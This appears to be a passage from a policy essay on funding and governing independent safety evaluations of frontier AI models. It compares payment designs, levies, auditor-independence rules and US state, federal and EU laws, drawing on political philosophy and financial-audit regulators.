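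Rawls thought *Buckley* was badly mistaken. He counted equal political influence among the basic liberties a constitution should protect, so a limit on spending could serve liberty as well as restrict it. He accepted limits on campaign money if they didn't favour any political view, didn't place an undue burden on particular groups and were sensibly designed to give citizens fair influence. A cap could meet these conditions if it applied equally to Leading the Future and Public First, but not if it applied only to opponents of AI regulation.

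Critics also think the Court has defined corruption too narrowly. Torres-Spelliscy (2019) argues that it has made the word mean "less and less", and reports that some politicians have had jury convictions overturned after citing *Citizens United* or *McDonnell v. United States*. In *McDonnell*, decided in 2016, the Court threw out the conviction of a former governor of Virginia who had taken more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman. It ruled that arranging a meeting for someone is not by itself an official act under the bribery law. This matters because donations can buy meetings, as the experiment with members of Congress showed, though access may be worth less than a changed decision.

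Democracy 21 (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on political money, claims that Elon Musk received enormous power over the government in return for spending more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. The example is relevant to AI because Musk's company SpaceX now owns a frontier developer. But the spending doesn't prove a bargain, since Trump may have given Musk a job because they already agreed.

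The Court has been stricter when money might affect a judge. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the head of a coal company had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to the court that would hear the company's appeal against a $50 million verdict. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge had to step aside because the risk of bias was too high, even without proof that he was actually biased. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), it had ruled against a system in which a mayor acted as judge and received a payment only if he convicted the defendant.

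These two decisions apply to courts, not private AI evaluators, but they show how objections to purchased influence can still hold where the right to political speech is broad. A developer may have a constitutional right to advertise against a testing law, but that doesn't give it a right to choose who tests its model or to pay the tester according to the result. A legislature could require evaluators to be independent without limiting what developers say about them.

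In the United States, the First Amendment therefore blocks the version of the four-step argument that would forbid rich people and companies from spending on debates about AI safety law. Someone who agrees with Rawls can call this a mistake in American law, and many democracies limit election spending more strictly. But the constitutional objection is a weak defense of a developer's control over an evaluator's report.

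### Paying for review and paying for its result

The difference between paying for a review and paying for its result depends on what the payment changes. A fixed fee isn't enough, because an evaluator may still hope for more work. Its total financial reward for a favourable report is

*R* = *b* + Δ × *V*

Here *b* is any bonus for a favourable result, *V* is the profit from future work, and Δ is how much a favourable report raises the chance of getting that work. For example, *R* is $600,000 if there is no bonus, *V* is $3 million, and Δ is 20 percentage points.

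A payment clearly supports review when *R* is close to zero. An evaluator who receives a fixed fee and expects no further work from the developer can report a danger without losing money. If the evaluator receives free access or compute, *b* and *V* include the value of those benefits as well as cash, so *R* may still be above zero even if the evaluator refuses a fee.

But a developer can influence a result without rewarding the evaluator for it. It might pay only for tests of harmless abilities such as spelling, or stop the evaluator from disclosing a serious fault it finds. The developer therefore also has to give up control over the questions, the test conditions and the publication of the findings, apart from narrow protection for secrets. Otherwise, it can pay for a report that is misleadingly reassuring even though every sentence in it is true.

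Money for staff or compute usually passes this test if the evaluator decides how to use it. Money for a faster review may pass if the deadline leaves enough time for the work. Paying for a wider scope is harder to classify. More testing is usually good, but whoever pays for it also directs the evaluator's attention. A payment for silence or for a favourable conclusion fails even if both sides disclose it.

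### Four cases

The table uses invented cases to show how far the positions disagree. Walzer, Satz, Sandel and Rawls did not discuss these cases, so the table shows how their reasons would apply. The "market view" combines the arguments for pricing scarce slots and for making those who create a risk pay for it.

| | Auctioned slots that double capacity | Rival pays for a deeper test | Compute for an evaluator chosen by lot | Small developer cannot afford a compulsory audit |
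|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Danger should decide the order, not wealth | A rival's money should not decide who gets more scrutiny | Acceptable if only qualified evaluators enter | Permission should depend on safety, not on paying a fee |
| Satz | Acceptable if poorer developers and the public also gain | Acceptable if the competitor and the public are treated fairly | Acceptable | Keep the audit and help with the cost |
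| Sandel | The institute may start to see review as a product | The rival may turn an inquiry into a weapon | Acceptable if the donor expects nothing back | An audit should not become a privilege for the rich |
| Rawls | Little objection unless buyers also gain influence over policy | Poorer critics should also be able to get tests done | Acceptable, but the donor still affects public priorities | The rules should not let only rich companies take part |
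| Market view | Use the auction | Allow it if the findings are true | Allow it, but choose competent evaluators | The developer pays or keeps its model off the market |

Suppose a public institute tests one model a month and 12 developers are waiting. If it draws the order by lot, a developer waits 6.5 months on average for its test to be finished. Suppose the institute instead auctions the first four places and uses the money to test two models a month. The four winners finish within two months, and the other eight finish over the next four months, after an average wait of 4.5 months. Even the developers that lost the auction wait two months less on average than they would have if the order had been drawn by lot.

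That result strongly supports the market view, but it depends on the extra capacity arriving at once. If the institute needs a year to hire and train new evaluators, it will still test only one model a month during that year. The four winners will be tested in the first four months, and the losers will wait 8.5 months on average, two months longer than under the lottery.

The order of testing also matters more if developers can release their models before the test. A poorer developer's dangerous model could then be on the market for months while the institute tested a safer one. If developers had to wait for the test before release, the delay would mostly harm the developer. The institute could reduce the danger by reserving some places for the riskiest models and auctioning only the rest.

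The institute would also come to rely on bidders for half its capacity. Satz describes research by the economist Susanna Loeb on a similar problem in school funding. Rich districts that can raise unlimited extra money for their own schools may lose interest in supporting state funding for everyone. Developers that could buy an early test might likewise stop pressing for a larger public budget, or legislators might use the auction income as a reason to cut it. The auction is therefore defensible if it pays for more tests than the public budget covers, and if the bidders have no say in the findings.

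Suppose one company pays an evaluator for 3,000 runs on a competitor's model, while its own model has had only 300. The company has paid for accurate information and may well have helped the public. But even if both models fail equally often, the competitor's will probably look more dangerous because it was tested more.

Banning the deeper test that the rival pays for would discard useful evidence. Journalists, competitors and dissatisfied customers often have selfish reasons for exposing a fault, but the fault is still real. However, the evaluator should choose the method, publish the result even if the competitor's model does well, and disclose who paid and how many runs it did. A stronger rule would require the rival to fund the same test of its own model. At $10 a run, that would raise the price from $30,000 to $60,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

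The rule would be harder on a small developer or a university group with a serious concern about a large company's model. An evaluator could waive it for them, since a university group usually has no product that would benefit from the comparison. Otherwise the rule, which is meant to make scrutiny fair, would mostly protect large companies from poorer critics.

**Compute by lottery.** In this case, a rich developer donates a large amount of compute, and an independent body randomly picks one of 20 qualified evaluators to receive it. The winner can use the compute on any company's models. Each evaluator has a 5% chance of winning the next gift whether it praises or criticises the donor. Δ in the equation above is therefore zero, and evaluators have no financial reason to please the donor as long as the scheme continues.

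This gift is acceptable under all the positions, which suggests that their main objection isn't to rich people paying for evaluation. But the donor still has some influence. If harsh reports made the donor cancel the whole scheme, all 20 evaluators would lose their chance of another gift and might become more careful about what they wrote. Someone also has to decide who qualifies for the draw, and a donor that could exclude its fiercest critic would regain much of the control that the lottery took away.

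The gift would also have to be real computing power, not credits for the donor's own models. Credits would encourage evaluators to study the donor's models instead of its competitors'. Even real computing power would not give the winner the right to examine a closed model's internals.

**The audit that costs too much.** A law requires an audit that costs $500,000, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 25% for one that takes in $2 million. Both companies' models have the same dangerous abilities. The small company asks for an exemption because it can't pay.

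Exempting a small company from the audit would help the company but put everyone its model might harm at greater risk. Supporters of the market view also make a good argument that a business that can't afford to check a dangerous product probably can't pay for the damage from an accident either. But if the law makes companies pay or leave the market, a small company with a safe model may close because it can't afford the audit, while a richer, less careful one stays in business.

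Sandel discusses how, at one point in the American Civil War, men drafted into the Union army could pay the government $300 to avoid serving. The price was the same for everyone, but it was about a year's wages for a labourer. A flat audit fee is less objectionable because rich companies pay it to undergo a duty rather than escape one, but it still burdens poor companies much more than rich ones.

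Satz's concern about vulnerability also applies. If a larger developer offered to pay for the audit in exchange for a share of the small company or control over its technology, the small company might accept terms it would normally refuse. The larger developer would then have used a safety law to gain power over a competitor, without influencing the audit's findings.

Charging according to revenue would answer most of these objections. At 0.1% of revenue, the small company would pay $2,000 and the large one $20 million, enough to cover both audits and many others. The auditor would have to examine both models equally thoroughly, because having less money doesn't make a developer's model safer for the public.

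## Ways to separate payment from control

Charging developers according to revenue settles who pays for an audit. A developer could still hire a lenient auditor, limit its questions or keep its report private. Any safety review involves at least six decisions:

- who pays
- who chooses the evaluator
- who sets the scope
- who grants access to models, records and staff
- who publishes the findings
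- who acts on the result

A design separates payment from control if paying gives a developer no power over the other five decisions. Changing only who pays may achieve little. METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still invited it, helped choose the questions, supplied the data and redacted the report. Assigning evaluators at random would also do little if a developer could then refuse to show them the model.

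### Four designs

Most outside evaluation of frontier models now takes place under voluntary contracts. A government could instead test models with its own staff, charge every developer a levy to pay evaluators the government assigns, or order a particular developer to pay for a review.

| Decision | Voluntary contract | Direct public testing | Pooled levy with assigned evaluators | Review ordered by a regulator |
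|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Taxpayers | All developers, by a formula | The developer under review |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Government | Administrator of the fund | Regulator, or developer with its approval |
| Who sets the scope | Both sides negotiate | Government | Administrator and evaluator, within legal limits | Regulator |
| Who grants access | Developer | Developer, unless a law compels it | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, under a legal duty |
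| Who publishes | Depends on the contract | Government | Fund or evaluator, under fixed rules | Regulator, if anyone |
| Who acts on the result | Developer | Developer, unless government has legal powers | Regulators and courts | Regulator |

When a public body tests models directly, the developer no longer pays for the testing but still controls access to the model. UK AISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and more public compute would not change that. A levy scheme can likewise pay for evaluators and assign them, but a separate legal duty is needed to make developers admit them.

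In a review ordered by a regulator, the developer pays the full cost but has little control, because the regulator sets the questions and decides what to do with the answers. A government can therefore separate payment from control without pooling developers' money, as long as it has legal power over the developers. The institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States lack that power.

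### How financial regulators divide the work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on two examples from finance. One is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the firms that audit publicly traded companies. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a selection of their audits and can punish firms that do poor work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

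Listed companies and securities brokers must pay the PCAOB a fee, and those that refuse face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, approves the PCAOB's budget and fees. A company can't reduce its fee by complaining about an inspection, and it has no say in which audits the PCAOB inspects.

The PCAOB's fees pay for checking auditors, but a listed company still chooses its own auditor and pays it directly. The PCAOB is therefore good evidence that a law can make companies fund a watchdog they don't control, but not that assigning auditors works. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence for that, although it tested assignment together with other changes.

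The law that created the PCAOB also stops auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban on AI evaluators selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A ban of this kind would have addressed Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron, but it might not cover Accenture, because much of Accenture's financial interest in Anthropic comes from helping other businesses use Claude. To cover Accenture, the ban would have to include income that depends on the developer's products, whoever pays it.

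The second example is Britain's *skilled-person review*. If the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, suspects that a bank has weak controls against money laundering, it can order an independent expert to investigate. The FCA sets the questions. It can appoint the expert itself or let the bank choose one the FCA approves, and the bank pays either way. The expert reports to the FCA, which can then order changes or begin enforcement.

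An AI regulator with this power could have ordered OpenAI to pay for a fuller investigation of the Hugging Face attack, including the subjects that the agreement with METR left out. If the regulator had appointed METR, METR would not have needed to worry that a harsh report would keep it from being invited again.

Skilled-person reviews have two weaknesses as a model for AI. They usually begin after a regulator suspects a problem, so they can't replace routine testing before release. The reports are usually confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

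### A fund that assigns the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose combining a compulsory levy with licensed evaluators. One body would decide which independent verification organisations are qualified and would check their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and assign evaluators. A typical evaluation would proceed as follows:

1. Companies pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
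2. Qualified evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan that lists their questions, methods and the access they need.
3. A committee compares prices only among bids that meet the technical and security requirements. It can also rotate work among qualified evaluators.
4. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but cannot pick a replacement.
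5. If the company refuses to hand over something the evaluator needs, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
6. The company can correct problems or dispute findings, and the evaluator retests any repairs. A separate panel examines technical disputes.
7. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what the findings mean for them.

The fund would pay evaluators for finishing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. If a developer withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this rule, a developer might do better by hiding a weakness than by letting someone test it.

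A developer would no longer decide whether an evaluator gets its next job, which removes most of the evaluator's financial reason to please the developer. The evaluator would have a new reason to please the fund administrator. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this by keeping the evaluation findings from the administrator, which would need to know only whether the evaluator had completed each stage. But quality checks would affect future assignments, so whoever judged quality would have considerable influence.

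Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court that had to act on it. The public would receive only a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This would protect trade secrets better than full publication, but outsiders could not check whether the overall result followed from the evidence.

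No one has tried this system on AI, and most of the bodies it needs don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation, and organisations like theirs could gain from a large compulsory fund. That possible gain is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but hardly a reason to reject it, since developers also have a financial interest in the current arrangement.

### Conditions that evaluators can set themselves

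Evaluators can change some of the six decisions without a new law by refusing work on bad terms. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), these include rules on access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest). Kalkar and colleagues recommend a recusal rule for anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation or has a close family member who does.

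Such conditions work only if all evaluators insist on them. If one evaluator demands 20 business days and another accepts four, a developer in a hurry can choose the second. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the Forum's standard. An evaluator that refused so short a period would have kept its standards, but the model might then have been released without any biological testing from outside OpenAI.

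*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out eight principles for auditing a whole company instead of one model at a time. They cover the risks to examine, the company-wide view, the level of confidence, access, continuous monitoring, independence, rigour and clear reporting. Such an audit would examine who could steal a model's weights and how managers make safety decisions, even if the company never released the model.

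The framework grades audits by how much an auditor has to take on trust, using four *AI Assurance Levels*:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited assessment that relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
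| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would help readers interpret a favourable report. When a developer passes an AAL-1 audit, the auditor has still had to trust much of what the developer said. Findings would also expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, for instance after a model update.

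To protect auditors' independence, the framework would make them disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts so that developers couldn't shop for better terms. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. The framework also recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with government-approved standards.

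But the framework mostly leaves open who should pay, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Its contributors included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so it has support from people who do this work. A developer could adopt most of it and still choose its own auditor, as listed companies do under the PCAOB.

### A levy on three unequal developers

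Suppose a fund needs $60 million a year to evaluate three developers, and each pays in proportion to its revenue. If *B* is the budget and *r*ᵢ is one developer's revenue, that developer pays

feeᵢ = *B* × *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)

With combined revenue of $50 billion, the rate is 0.12%. The administrator divides $45 million among tests according to risk and the amount of work. The other $15 million pays for retests, research on methods, public reporting and administration.

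| Developer | Annual revenue | Levy | Spent on its tests | Levy if A leaves | Levy if A and B leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $48 million | $20 million | None | None |
| B | $9 billion | $10.8 million | $15 million | $36 million | None |
| C | $1 billion | $1.2 million | $10 million | $4 million | $25 million |
| Total | $50 billion | $60 million | $45 million | $40 million | $25 million |

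A pays 80% of the levy and receives 44% of the testing, while C pays 2% and receives 22%. This split is reasonable because the fund exists to protect the public and C's model may be just as dangerous as A's, even though it would be a bad deal for A if A were buying a service.

If the fund is voluntary, A can leave. The fund would then save the $20 million it spends on A's tests, but it would still need $40 million. B and C would each have to pay more than three times as much as before, even though nobody would be testing their largest competitor. B might well leave too, and C would then owe 2.5% of its revenue. If the rate stayed at 0.12% after A left, B and C would contribute only $12 million, less than half of what their own tests cost.

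A's threat to leave could therefore influence the fund even if A never mentioned any particular report. A compulsory levy would largely remove that threat, because A would have to pay for as long as it did business in the country. Collecting fees a year in advance and keeping a reserve would give the administrator time to recover if A went bankrupt or challenged the levy in court.

Even then, A would have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller fund. Halving the budget would save it $24 million a year, nearly three times what Anthropic would spend on federal lobbying in a year at its record quarterly rate. To make the fund less dependent on A, the legislature could cap any developer's share at half the budget. A would then pay $30 million, B $27 million and C $3 million. B and C would each pay 0.3% of their revenue, four times A's rate of 0.075%.

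It also matters what the charge is based on. A 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would collect 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimated that the largest companies would each pay $10 million to $50 million. The charge would rise automatically as the industry grew, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so it could miss much of what they use. A charge on revenue would cover too much of Google's business, because most of its parent company's income comes from advertising. A legislature could charge only AI revenue, but it would then need to stop companies from recording that revenue under another heading.

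The Tech Policy Press plan would begin with voluntary contributions, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, shows the strength and weakness of such funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back, and the trust holds the contracts with board members. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, the board still depends on Meta to add more money. The trust protects current members from being dismissed for a decision Meta dislikes, but it can't guarantee that the board will exist in ten years.

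### What current laws decide

American states have begun to regulate AI auditors, but none of the main state laws uses a fund to assign them. The table shows how laws in California, Illinois and the European Union handle each of the six decisions.

| Decision | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, when the Commission investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company may pay | Developer | Public funds |
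| Who chooses the evaluator | Company | Developer | Commission |
| Who sets the scope | Company and auditor, unless another law does | The law, using the developer's own safety framework | Commission |
| Who grants access | Company | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, on the Commission's demand |
| Who publishes | The auditor reports to the company | Developer, with redactions | Commission, within confidentiality rules |
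| Who acts on the result | No one has to, though courts may consider an audit | State attorney general | Commission |

California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one. The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for that status by 1 January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets evaluators charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but forbids payment that depends on the result. So a developer can still choose, pay and replace its evaluator.

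Earlier versions of SB 813 rewarded developers for taking part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The final version omits that presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. The change gives developers less reason to volunteer, but it also prevents them from buying strong legal protection from evaluators they chose.

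AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits that another California law requires. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company during its audit, and they must describe any gaps in the evidence. But their report goes to the company, and the law explicitly allows the company to pay them a reasonable amount. The legislature also dropped an earlier version's 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with the company after the audit, leaving a restriction that covers only the audit itself, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

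Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that these laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. If California made audits compulsory, it would already have rules for auditors, but developers would still choose and pay the auditors under those rules.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. From 2028, SB 315 requires a yearly audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and has adequate internal controls. The law requires the framework to address catastrophic risks, but the developer writes it, so one that makes few specific promises will give its auditor less to check.

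The developer also controls much of what others learn from the audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the developer may remove trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state and publishing it. The law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The developer must keep that version while it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so the state might still obtain it through a lawsuit.

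The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. AI companies backed the bill, and it passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety* (2026). Audits are a new duty and the public gains from them, so the companies' support doesn't make the bill a case of capture, but it may show that developers don't find this kind of audit very threatening.

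The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators, but if developers could still choose among the licensed ones, they could look for the most lenient. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have developers hire licensed evaluators themselves and would protect those evaluators from most lawsuits. This would lower the legal risk of publishing a harsh finding, but also of doing careless work.

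Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill on the last of the six decisions. Kalkar and colleagues report that the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it could also leave nobody with the power to make a developer fix a serious weakness that an evaluator had found.

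The EU gives public officials the most control. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model or its source code. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 experts, established in June 2026. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel can issue an alert that triggers the Commission's investigative powers, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents.

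In ordinary cases, though, European law leaves most of the testing to developers. The Commission's powers resemble a skilled-person review paid for with public money, and they will protect people only if the Commission is willing to use them and has enough staff to do so.

### Small firms and small evaluators

Basing a levy on revenue doesn't reduce the work of taking part, and a developer with ten employees might have to spend weeks preparing documents and answering questions. Illinois avoids this by exempting companies below its revenue threshold, but the exemption would also cover a small company that built a dangerous model. A legislature could instead use a short, free test for small developers and require a full evaluation only if the result was worrying.

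Kalkar and colleagues would extend independent verification to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. This makes sense because a model that is safe for drafting emails may be unfair when a company uses it to reject job applicants. But it would bring in many more businesses. They suggest requiring verification only for uses where the harm could be severe or hard to reverse and existing supervision isn't enough.

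Rules for auditors can also be too expensive for small evaluators. California officials estimated that a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If registration fees covered the full cost and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a university group or small non-profit might give up. The final law differs and may cost less, and the state could charge small auditors lower fees.

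### Are there enough evaluators?

A compulsory system needs enough people to carry out the assessments. Suppose six frontier developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes as much work as Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, 24 person-months. The 12 assessments would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full-time. If each assessment needed separate teams for biology, hacking and model behaviour, and each team did 24 person-months of work, the total would be 72 people. That is more than METR's entire staff, but it could be possible to hire and train that many by 2028.

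The number of evaluators needed grows quickly if the law requires more assessments. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Testing every release to the same depth would take about 216 people, and testing high-risk uses in hospitals, schools and banks would take many more. The shortage of evaluators is therefore a good reason to limit the number of evaluations at first, but a weaker reason to let developers choose the evaluators, since they would be choosing from the same small group.

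That small group also creates a problem that paying evaluators differently won't solve. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that found close social ties and similar ideas about risk among evaluators and developers' staff. An evaluator might go easy on a developer because a friend works there, or might overlook a danger that neither group takes seriously. Rules that make people wait before changing jobs can reduce these conflicts of interest, but they shrink the pool of evaluators further. The fund could pay to train people from other fields, such as medicine and education, though they would need time to learn how to test AI systems.

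### Capture of the fund and political control

A fund gives developers and evaluators one institution to influence instead of many separate contracts. As Stigler's theory of regulation predicts, developers might press for cheap, predictable tests, and evaluators might press for more tests than the public needs or for entry rules that keep out competitors.

Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and evaluators off the fund's governing body, give committee members fixed terms and publish a yearly audit of its accounts. They point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the American government and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review the research, and the sponsors take no part in judging it. Having two sponsors with different interests also makes it harder for either to control the results by threatening to leave.

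Even a well-designed overseer can fail. The accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because its staff had used confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. People it had hired from the PCAOB helped it get the information. The equivalent in AI would be a developer hiring someone from the fund and learning which models evaluators would test next, and how.

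A California law, SB 813, requires working groups to advise on the criteria for evaluators. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' advice is useful because they know which tests are practical. The agency could reduce the risk of industry capture by publishing that advice and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, as the bill's source. Fathom also produced a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Few respondents can have known much about such organisations, so the result is weak evidence that the public wants this particular design.

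Public testers depend less on developers' money, but politicians have more influence over them. A government could cut a tester's budget, delay a harsh report about a favoured company or investigate a company it disliked. During the American government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, an evaluation of Claude by an agency under White House control could have looked political even if the work was honest.

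The PCAOB's history shows how hard it can be to protect an overseer from politics in the United States. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had left the president with too little control over the board's members by making them too hard to remove. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but that provision didn't become law.

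Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a private non-profit could oversee evaluators, which might protect it from changes of government and limits on public salaries. It would still need a law to collect the levy and make developers open their records, and a later legislature could repeal that law. Splitting the work among several evaluators and giving them a legal right to publish would give some protection, because an official who wanted to hide a finding would have to silence more than one organisation.
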